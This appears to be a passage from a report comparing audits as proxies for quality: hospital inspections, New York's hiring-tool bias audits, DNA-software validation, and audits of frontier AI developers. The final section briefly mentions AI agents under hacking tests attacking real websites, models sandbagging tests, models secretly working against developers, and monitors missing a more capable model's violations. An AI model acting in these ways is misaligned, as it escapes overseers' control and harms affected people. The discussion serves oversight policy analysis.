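These faults differ from those of 2008. An unannounced visit is a good way to see how staff treat patients, but what an inspector saw in 2014 is poor evidence about a ward in 2024, when most of the staff may have changed. An inspector who doesn't know hospitals may also resort to checking what anybody can check, such as whether a form is complete. Besides criticising staffing and delays, Dash thought the regulator paid too little attention to patients' outcomes in its framework.

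The CQC accepted the main recommendations of both reviews and promised to appoint at least three chief inspectors, for hospitals, primary care and adult social care. In October 2025 it consulted on replacing its single framework with a separate one for each sector, and on adding descriptions of what care at each rating should look like. It also proposed that inspectors choose ratings by professional judgement, as legal aid's peer reviewers already did, instead of adding up scores. These changes should make the ratings easier to defend, but they will do little for a hospital's patients if its next inspection is years away.

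### When a score has tracked care

The four-hour target did some good even where managers cared only about their figures, because waiting is dangerous for some patients and a hospital that actually shortens the wait helps them. A written policy on dignity, by contrast, helps nobody until a nurse acts on it. In practice, Baker's point about distortion means that a score is safer to reward when the work that raises it also helps patients.

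The target also shows why someone other than the hospital should hold the evidence. Ambulance services timed their own journeys, and some apparently changed the times, but they could not have changed patients' survey answers or when a patient died.

Hospitals can partly control even their mortality ratios. A hospital can't hide a death, but its staff record the diagnoses from which analysts calculate expected deaths, so describing patients as sicker lowers the ratio. Bevan and Hood also mention anecdotal evidence that once surgeons' death rates become public, surgeons avoid high-risk patients, who may have the most to gain from an operation.

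They also give the example of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistician used historical data to show that routine monitoring of deaths would have flagged Shipman in 1988. But Shipman seems to have stopped killing when he thought he was under suspicion. If he had known about the monitoring and its alarm threshold, he would probably have stayed below it.

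An independent outcome measure, such as a death rate, is therefore most useful when nobody is rewarded for it and a high figure leads to a visit. Mid Staffordshire's high death rate gave investigators a reason to go to Stafford, where they saw enough to rule out bad record-keeping as the whole explanation.

Counting deaths also misses most of what the families at Stafford described, since patients left in soiled sheets for hours usually survive. Patients can report that kind of neglect. In the Healthcare Commission's own 2007 survey of inpatients, the trust was among the worst fifth in the country on 39 of 62 questions, including whether staff had treated patients with respect and dignity. The Commission's next rating of the trust's quality was "good."

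## Do required audits show that an AI tool works? Evidence from hiring and DNA analysis

An employer that screens job applicants with software never learns how the people it rejected would have done the job, so hiring has no outcome measure equivalent to a hospital's death rate. Rejected applicants, in turn, rarely learn why they were rejected. Both employers and applicants could use an audit that showed whether the software picks the right people.

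New York City requires a narrower audit. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen candidates for a job or promotion with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool. Enforcement began in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), no other government had yet required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

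### Calculating the impact ratio

For a tool that picks people to go forward, the city's rules require the auditor to calculate each group's selection rate and divide it by the highest group's rate.

selection rate = people selected ÷ people who applied

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

The auditor does this separately for men and women, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women. In the city's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women. The rates are 48% and 47%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.98. The tool also selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 52% and 44%, which gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.84.

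Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants.

American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it to. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool scored 0.5 could publish the figure and keep using the tool, although someone might sue under other discrimination laws.

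### A perfect ratio from a useless tool

Suppose that 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and that 40 of the men and 40 of the women would be good at it. A tool picks names at random and selects 50 men and 50 women. Both selection rates are 25%, so the impact ratio is 1.0, the best possible. But only about 20 of the 100 people selected would be good at the job, the same proportion as among all the applicants, so the tool has not helped the employer find good candidates.

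| How the tool picks | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Good men selected | Good women selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50 of 200 | 50 of 200 | 1.0 | 10 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Accurately | 50 of 200 | 50 of 200 | 1.0 | 36 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Accurately for men, at random for women | 50 of 200 | 50 of 200 | 1.0 | 36 of 40 | 10 of 40 |

The tool in the last row is worse than useless, because it gives a man who would be good at the job a 90% chance of selection and an equally good woman a 25% chance. It still passes its bias audit with a perfect score. The ratio therefore doesn't detect this kind of bias or show whether the tool works.

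Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions only in German and scored 6 out of 9 for competence in English. If the app was equally wrong about everyone, its impact ratios could still have been excellent. Consumer Reports also mentions a tutoring company that settled a claim that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Local Law 144 doesn't cover age or disability, so an auditor who followed the city's formula would have had no reason to compare rejections by age.

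Using the median can also hide unequal outcomes. If an employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers out of 400 applicants, all 20 could be men even though exactly half of each sex scored above the median. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 published audits they could find for *Auditing the Audits* and concluded that the required figures do not represent how employers use these tools.

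### Pooled and missing data

An auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide disparities at each one. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply to each of two companies. One company selects 60 men and 40 women, and the other selects 40 men and 60 women. Each has an impact ratio of 0.67, low enough to draw a regulator's attention. Together they selected 100 men and 100 women, so the pooled ratio is 1.0. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) argues for calculating the ratio for each position, as American employment standards already do, and warns that the city's official example seems to pool all the data.

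The calculation excludes applicants who don't state their sex or race, though the auditor must report how many there were. The city's example leaves out 250 people. Suppose 125 of them were white and 125 were Black, and the tool selected 75 of the white applicants and 35 of the Black applicants. Including them would lower the ratio for Black applicants from 0.84 to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often be hiding a breach of the four-fifths rule.

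Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a single selection can change a small group's ratio substantially. In the city's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, an impact ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would raise it to 0.90. But Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of impact ratios under this rule, mostly for Indigenous groups. Auditors could get a usable figure for a small group by combining several years of data.

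### Employers decide whether the law applies

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers for corrections. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

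The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two companies could therefore use the same software and only one of them need an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can't check such a claim, so Wright and colleagues could not say how many employers were complying, a problem they call "null compliance". Their sample was also mostly companies that hire Cornell University graduates, and employers of less educated workers may behave differently.

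The published results look suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8, although people in the audit industry had told the researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms also had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. That may have been sound legal advice, because the city can fine an employer at most $1,500 a day for one violation, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a published ratio could cost far more. Unlike the audits that plants in Gujarat paid for, which hid pollution, these audits may well be honest, but employers can choose not to publish them.

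### Auditors working under the law

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists about the law for *Auditing Work* (2024). Getting the data was often the hardest part of an audit. The law puts its duties on employers, but the company that built the tool usually holds the data and may not want to share it. One auditor described having to be aggressive with such a company to get what the audit needed.

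The auditors also had a lot of freedom. One said anybody acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of a client's data that "would give stellar results". The rules prohibit guessing applicants' race or sex, but some auditors said people still inferred both from names. A client with no data on sex assumed that half of its applicants were women, because about half of Americans are. Some employers had another department do the audit and called the audit independent. Several auditors sold advice to the companies they audited.

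Back-checks like those in Gujarat would suit this law unusually well, because two auditors with the same applicants' records should get the same ratio. A second auditor who collected the data again would soon find cherry-picked rows or invented demographics. The ratios would then be accurate, but they still wouldn't show whether a tool works, because one that picked applicants at random would score 1.0.

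### The State Comptroller's audit

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

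The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had not used its workbook for such reviews or sought the help available from the city's technology office.

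Nobody has fully investigated the 17 potential violations, and one company could account for several. But these companies had published an audit, so they were probably among the more careful ones.

The Comptroller's staff also tested the city's helpline by calling it and posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. The department had received very few complaints, and its files couldn't show why. After the test, it seems at least as likely that complaints were getting lost as that employers were behaving well. Most applicants also don't know enough about the software to complain.

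The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had found. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, which could produce some evidence about the tools themselves.

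### Is a narrow measure good enough?

Defenders of Local Law 144 can reasonably say that a city has to start with something it can enforce. An impact ratio comes from a fixed formula, so anyone with the data can recalculate it and compare employers, whereas no inspector could apply a rule that hiring software must be good. The calculation is so standard that Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built software to do it, which they describe in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. The ratio also measures what happened to real applicants, which makes it a better proxy for fairness than a written policy on equal opportunity.

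The law has had some useful side effects. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that clients had begun to discuss how they use AI. Another auditor described the law as a bad but necessary first attempt.

So far, though, the city has gained little from either advantage. It has hardly enforced the measure, and pooled data, missing groups and unpublished audits make comparisons unreliable. Wright and colleagues suggest requiring an audit for every tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever the employer says about how it uses the results. They also suggest that employers should send their audits to one public collection. Both changes seem sensible and could be made without a new measure.

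They also suggest a minimum ratio, which is riskier. It would keep the tools with the most unequal selection rates out of use. But a company can bring almost any tool's ratio closer to 1.0 by having the tool make more of its choices at random, so a company could meet the minimum by making its tool worse. Illinois's human rights law has instead prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

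The larger danger is that people will think the audit shows more than it does. Gerchick and colleagues recall that when the law took effect, one news outlet said companies would have to prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". Such misunderstanding can lead to what researchers call "audit-washing", in which an audit gives a poor system credibility it hasn't earned. An employer can truthfully announce that its tool passed an independent bias audit, and applicants will assume somebody checked whether it works.

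### Testing software that reads mixed DNA

Software for interpreting DNA is much easier to test. A laboratory can mix DNA from people whose profiles it already knows, run the software on the mixture and see whether it gives the right answer. American laboratories have to do this before they use such software in criminal cases, so the required check directly tests whether the software works.

The software deals with samples that contain DNA from several people, such as a swab from a shoe or a gun. It produces a likelihood ratio:

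likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed ÷ probability if an unknown person did instead

A ratio of 1,000 means the results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect's DNA is in the mixture than if it is not. A ratio below 1 is evidence that it is not. The analyst first has to tell the software how many people contributed DNA, and a wrong number can change the ratio. In March 2025 the makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said that 91 American laboratories were using it and that it had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

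In 2020 the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a standard for these tests. It requires a laboratory's studies to "address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision. Sensitivity is how reliably the software includes people whose DNA is in the sample, specificity is how reliably it excludes everyone else, and precision is how much the answer varies when the analyst runs the same sample again. The laboratory must use samples like those in its real cases, including poor-quality samples, and must "consider" what happens when the analyst gets the number of contributors wrong.

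Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, compared the standard with the five reports they could find in a public collection, all on STRmix. They use the word "audits" loosely for these studies, because the laboratory is testing a product it plans to use, and in at least one case the developer seems to have done some or all of the work.

The researchers concluded that all five reports could count as compliant but fell short of what the standard was meant to achieve, at every stage they examined.

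| Stage | What the standard aims for | What the laboratories did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | The software and its user together, on samples like those in real cases | Two gave the software the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a real case wouldn't know |
| Setting expectations | A definition of acceptable performance, fixed in advance | All five said that ratios for true contributors should be "high", without saying how high |
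| Measuring performance | Repeated tests on many kinds of sample | All five tested accuracy only on DNA from one person, the easiest kind |
| Judging the results | Limits on the kinds of sample the software may analyse | None used the software's failures to set such a limit |
| Reporting | Enough detail for an outsider to check the work | Reports often described samples only as "varying" in important respects |

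The software's results depend heavily on the analyst's estimate of how many people contributed DNA. In a 2021 report from New York City's medical examiner, analysts underestimated this number for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and in some of these the software then wrongly suggested that people whose DNA was present had not contributed. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach and the Maryland State Police supplied the correct number in their tests of sensitivity and specificity, so their results show only how the software performs when the analyst gets the number right.

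The Maryland laboratory reported that the software wrongly included people up to 1.3% of the time and wrongly excluded them up to 16% of the time, and that it had performed "as expected". Since the laboratory had never said what it expected, it could have written the same about almost any result. Another report from New York said that false inclusions were "not a failure of STRmix". This is partly right, because two people can have similar DNA, and a correct calculation may then point to the wrong one. But a false inclusion does a defendant just as much harm when the software has worked properly.

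### How "consider" and "address" let weak tests pass

A laboratory can "consider" a wrong number of contributors by entering an incorrect number and noting whether the likelihood ratio goes up or down. It doesn't have to find out how often the results then implicate an innocent person. Palm Beach addressed precision for a new version of STRmix partly by referring to its tests of an older version.

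The standard also covers accuracy and the analyst's choices in separate clauses, so a laboratory can study each without asking how the choices affect accuracy. It requires "sufficient" studies but sets no number and doesn't require laboratories to justify the number they choose. Maryland tested precision on one four-person sample, while New York used eight samples with two to five contributors, and both could comply. The standard doesn't define "limitations" either, although the purpose of the exercise depends on that term.

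Jin and colleagues read the standard as generously as they could, for instance by accepting two samples as "sufficient". They therefore showed what the wording permits, and an accreditor might well be stricter. Three of the reports are older than the standard, and only Maryland's claims to meet it. The board never listed its aims in one place, so the researchers inferred them from the standard and a fact sheet. Two of the five researchers regularly testify as experts in cases that involve this kind of evidence, so they have both a stake in the argument and long experience of these reports.

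The age of the reports does support one of their points. If laboratories could meet the standard with work they had finished before it existed, it can't have demanded much that was new. The board followed national rules on openness, balance and consensus, so we shouldn't assume that an AI audit standards board will produce demanding standards just because it is well constituted.

### What judges do with compliance

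A judge may have to decide whether the software's results are reliable enough for a jury to hear. In federal courts, one of several factors is whether standards exist for the technique. In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), a federal court in Pennsylvania found that the software complied with the relevant standards, including those from the academy's board, and counted this in favour of admitting the evidence. If Jin and colleagues are right about how little compliance requires, this is audit-washing with higher stakes than in hiring, and compliance should have carried little weight. Few judges have the training to see that for themselves.

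Other courts have gone beyond checking compliance and examined what the laboratory had tested. In *United States v. Ortiz* (2024) and *United States v. Johnston* (2025), judges excluded results because the samples were outside the range the laboratory's own studies had covered. In *United States v. Lewis* (2020), the court admitted some results and excluded others after a similar inquiry. The studies protected defendants in these cases because somebody could compare the sample at issue with those the laboratory had tested.

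That comparison is possible only if the report says what the laboratory tested, so a vague report makes it harder for a defence lawyer to show that a sample was out of range. Laboratories also have an incentive not to test their analysts' counts. We know that New York's analysts miscounted the contributors in 25 of 40 mixtures because New York tested them and published the result. A laboratory that supplies the true number of contributors in its tests also complies, but it produces no error figure for a lawyer to quote in court.

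### Is flexible wording necessary?

Laboratories have good reasons to want some freedom. They use different equipment and see different cases. A small county laboratory that never analyses five-person mixtures would waste time preparing dozens of them. Fixed sample numbers could also soon be out of date. A precise standard can also lead laboratories to run only the required tests and ignore a problem that nobody had listed.

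These reasons justify letting laboratories choose their own limits, but not letting them go without any. Jin and colleagues recommend that a standard specify who must do what, set a minimum amount of work and require the steps on which the conclusion depends. Before testing, a laboratory would have to state which samples it intends to analyse and what error rate it would accept. It might decide, for example, to use the software on four-person mixtures only if it wrongly included fewer than one person in 1,000. Another laboratory could choose a different figure. If either laboratory then failed its own test, a judge could see where it had failed.

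Auditors who have worked under Local Law 144 make a similar argument. Khoa Lam and others, cited by Jin and colleagues, argue that an auditor must be able to observe or verify each requirement, so that the answer is clear. The hiring law's calculation meets that condition, but its formula can't distinguish a good tool from a random one. ASB 018 addresses a better question, whether the software gives correct answers, but it lets laboratories decide afterwards what error rate is acceptable. Writing down that rate in advance would take a laboratory almost no effort. Laboratories may still resist doing so, because defence lawyers could cite any result that misses the target.

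## What audits of frontier AI developers examine

Someone testing DNA software only has to check whether it reads a mixture correctly. People use a frontier AI model for almost anything, so an auditor of its developer first has to decide what to examine.

Suppose a company promises that its model won't help anyone make a biological weapon. An auditor could examine the company's documents by reading its safety policy, or its internal controls by checking that staff followed the procedure for releasing the model. The auditor could also examine the model's behaviour by trying to get it to help make such a weapon, or harm from its use by looking for people to whom it had already given such help.

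Most current American audit arrangements date from the autumn of 2026. Earlier that year, AI agents being tested for their hacking ability attacked business and government websites, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The audits that lawmakers and companies have agreed on since then mainly examine internal controls.

### California's laws on AI auditors

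California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53 of 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report certain serious incidents. It doesn't require an audit. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but its supporters dropped the requirement to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

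On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. The first creates a public registry and, from 1 January 2029, bars anyone not on it from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit". The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has set up for its AI and needs in order to comply with state law.

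The auditor's report must describe any deficiencies, any important evidence the auditor couldn't get, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. The section on missing evidence could be valuable, since readers of a clean report rarely learn what the auditor didn't see. But the law has the auditor give the report to the company and doesn't require either to publish it.

Under SB 53, each developer writes its own framework. An auditor checking compliance would therefore compare what the company did with what it had promised, and a company that had promised little could easily pass.

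AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and on the contents of reports, provided they follow their profession's standards. Those standards also demand independence and competence, which makes this less of a loophole. But following them also counts as meeting the rule that the audit team must have any specialised expertise the job needs. The accountancy board will investigate complaints that an accounting firm lacked the expertise to audit an AI developer. Terzis and colleagues had expected accounting firms to gain this kind of advantage.

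Companies may pay their auditors, but auditors can't assess their own work or assign anyone to an audit who worked on its subject for the company in the past 12 months. An earlier draft of the law would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them only during the audit.

The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors called independent verification organisations. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate them for their expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, and applicants must describe the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The software industry group BSA objected that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for these auditors.

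SB 813 doesn't require companies to be audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to the law firm summary on Mondaq, the phrase is unclear, but courts may count an audit in a company's favour. The summary also suggests that companies may be able to reuse some existing work, including SOC 2 reports, the kind of report at issue in the allegations against Delve.

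Legislators first proposed something much closer to a judgement of safety, according to the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In an early version, private bodies would have certified AI models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. A later version included an "advanced safety standard", which would have covered the safety, reliability and security of a model in operation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Another defined a covered audit as one that assessed whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Legislators then replaced that definition with the one about internal controls.

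The weaker legal effect suits the narrower audit, because a clean report on a company's procedures is some evidence that the company was careful but would be a poor reason to presume that the model was safe.

### What California may require next

On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up both laws. The agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813. The deadline for the registry is probably 1 December 2027, the date given in Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* and in Mondaq's list of deadlines, although Mondaq gives 1 May elsewhere. Auditors will not be legally required to register until 2029.

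The order also asked the agency to consult experts on stronger rules. One idea was to place verification organisations inside frontier developers' laboratories, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. Another was to have these organisations verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers already file.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in mid-November and goes well beyond the September laws. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News) adds that licensed verification organisations would turn the standards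 into test procedures, get enough access to the models to run them, and give the state their unredacted findings.

Under this plan, an auditor would examine a model's behaviour against criteria that the company hadn't written. How well this worked would depend largely on the tests. An organisation that turned "the model must not help with cyberattacks" into 50 fixed questions would create a new proxy, and developers would soon learn to pass the test.

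None of this is binding without legislation. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to act quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

### The White House accord and other commitments

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on frontier AI. National Law Review describes its four layers:

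1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. It looks for dangers such as help with biological or chemical weapons and unexpected hacking.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
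4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with any problems.

Only the company has to examine the models directly. The outside auditor examines the company's methods for doing so, which is close to what Power called "the control of control". Still, "operating as intended" can be a demanding criterion. An auditor could apply it by reading a monitoring system's logs, or by having a model misbehave on purpose to see whether the system detects it.

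The accord leaves that choice open. It doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what methods to use or whether anyone will publish the results, and it has no legal force. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, quotes a White House statement about a follow-up meeting on 3 December. The companies promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will therefore choose their auditors before settling the standards those auditors are likely to use.

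The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, supports the bill, and that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, called for a committee vote in September. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may act faster than Congress.

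The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring tests of behaviour. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models that could pose serious risks across society. They can skip this if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for a qualified evaluator but find none. Signing is voluntary, but a company can use the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

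### OpenAI's four outside assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, partly to meet its commitments under the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the organisations will get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers have, depending on the assessment. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, versions of models saved during training, and conversations with the staff who did the work.

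| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, in two separate assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) |
| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's own tests of alignment after the main training, and how to improve them |
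| Goodfire | Models during training, to help find and fix faults |

Apollo examines both the model's behaviour and a control by testing whether a model could deceive its developer and whether anyone would find out. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests. An auditor who only checked that staff had run the tests would miss those gaps.

Goodfire's role is harder to call an audit because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish them. Its work may make the models safer, but if Goodfire materially helps to develop a model, AB 1405's rule against auditing one's own work could bar it from conducting a covered audit of that model later.

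The agreements will be hard to judge until OpenAI publishes the reports it has promised. The four assignments also don't provide an opinion on the company as a whole. Each assessor could do excellent work and find nothing wrong, yet OpenAI could still have a serious problem in an area none of them examined.

The arrangements differ both in what an outsider examines and in whether anyone has to take part.

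| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | What an outsider examines |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law, but no audit required | Nothing, though the public can read companies' frameworks |
| AB 1405 and SB 813 | Law, but audits are voluntary | Internal controls |
| California's November recommendations | Need legislation | Model behaviour, against state standards |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, including monitoring |
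| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Would require testing |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Model behaviour |
| OpenAI's agreements | First phase announced | Model behaviour, monitoring and the company's own tests |

None of these audits focuses on harm in use. The incident reports that SB 53 requires come closest, but companies write them, and the law doesn't require an outsider to check that they are complete. California's experts would shorten the deadline for the most serious reports from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Faster reports would help the state respond, but a developer often won't know what a user did with its model's answer.

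### The AI Assurance Levels

Most of these arrangements don't specify how deeply an auditor must look. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers of an audit can tell how much to rely on it. Some co-authors work at organisations that do such assessments, including Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, and that could gain work if companies adopt the proposal.

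At level 1, the auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one AI system. The auditor sends requests to several versions of the model, including some with safety filters switched off, and runs private tests for dangerous abilities such as writing working attack code. The auditor relies on written statements and a few interviews for most facts about the company. This process can reveal a dangerous ability that ordinary testing brings out, or an obvious gap between the company's policies and its documents, but not deliberate concealment. Some other industries wouldn't consider this level of review an audit.

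A Level 2 audit takes months, and the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, including partial access to the model's inner workings, samples of training logs, records of decisions and interviews across several departments. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, looks for "sandbagging" (a model deliberately doing badly on a test), and confirms that the tested model is the one customers use. This should catch carelessness and cherry-picked results. The auditor still assumes that the samples are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

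A Level 3 audit lasts several years, and the auditor may examine any system, decision or internal message that bears on safety. Automated monitoring tracks the models and the company's use of computing power, so it should detect a large secret training run. Someone other than the company must pay the auditor. A separate oversight body receives the full reports and can inspect the audit, much as back-checkers do.

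At level 4, auditors assume that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. Several teams work independently and make unannounced visits, records are hard to alter without leaving signs, and specialists take apart samples of computer hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They recommended level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, but possible in 2027 if large investments began soon. OpenAI's assessors appear to be getting access typical of level 2 or higher, but for narrower questions than a level 2 audit would cover.

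### Does a higher level get closer to safety?

For each level, *Frontier AI Auditing* gives an example of what an auditor might conclude.

| Level | Rough cost | Example of a clean conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000–$600,000 | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
| 2 | $1 million or more | The auditor got the same results as the company's own tests, and staff followed the release procedure |
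| 3 | Several million dollars a year | The company carried out no secret training runs above an agreed size |
| 4 | Several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion |

The level 1 conclusion is the least certain, but it is the most directly concerned with what the model can do to people. The others are mostly about whether the company did what it had said or agreed to do. These are only examples, and an auditor at a higher level would also test the model, with better access and more time. But they suggest that much of the extra money spent on higher-level audits goes toward being more certain about whether the company is honest.

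Auditors at higher levels do sometimes learn more about the danger itself. A level 3 auditor should learn about a more dangerous model that the company uses only internally, which a level 1 auditor may never discover. Access to a model's inner workings may also expose sandbagging that would make a dangerous model look harmless.

When the standard is a poor proxy for safety, however, better verification soon stops helping. Suppose that 80% of models that meet a company's safety standard are safe, compared with 30% of models that don't. If a clean audit leaves a 10% chance that the company's claim to meet the standard is false, a model that passes has a 75% chance of being safe (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3). Cutting that 10% to 1% raises the figure to 79.5%, and even perfect verification can't raise it above 80%. If 95% of models that met the standard were safe, a model that passed would have an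 88.5% chance of being safe, even with the 10% chance of a false claim.

These invented figures assume a fairly honest company. If the chance of a false claim were 50%, a model that passed would have only a 55% chance of being safe, and thorough verification would be worth far more. Such a high chance is plausible because investors' pressure to release models quickly could tempt companies to hide bad results.

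Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that even level 3 leaves uncertainties, including unknown weaknesses in the best current alignment techniques. An auditor could confirm that a company had applied the best current technique perfectly and still not know whether it works.

### The case for auditing controls

A finding about a model can become misleading within days or weeks, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. A level 2 audit takes months, so by the time it ends customers may be using a different version. But the company's release procedure will probably be the same, and a good procedure protects people from the next model as well.

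National Law Review similarly argues that a regulation requiring companies to have effective controls and independent tests of them may stay useful longer than one specifying exactly how to build a model.

The attacks of 2026 are another reason to audit controls. The agents were being tested at the time, so an auditor who examined only products on sale would have missed them. An auditor of controls could have asked what prevented an agent under test from reaching the internet.

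A monitoring system that catches this year's model breaking the rules may miss violations by a more capable model next year, even if staff run it exactly as before. An auditor who checks only that the system is switched on would pass it both times. Because a control's effectiveness depends on the model, auditors need to test the two together and repeat the test when the model changes.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine slow-changing matters such as governance closely but only periodically, carry out extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes daily. Auditors would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when one of them no longer held. This seems better than choosing between examining controls and examining models, though a company could never rely on last year's certificate alone.

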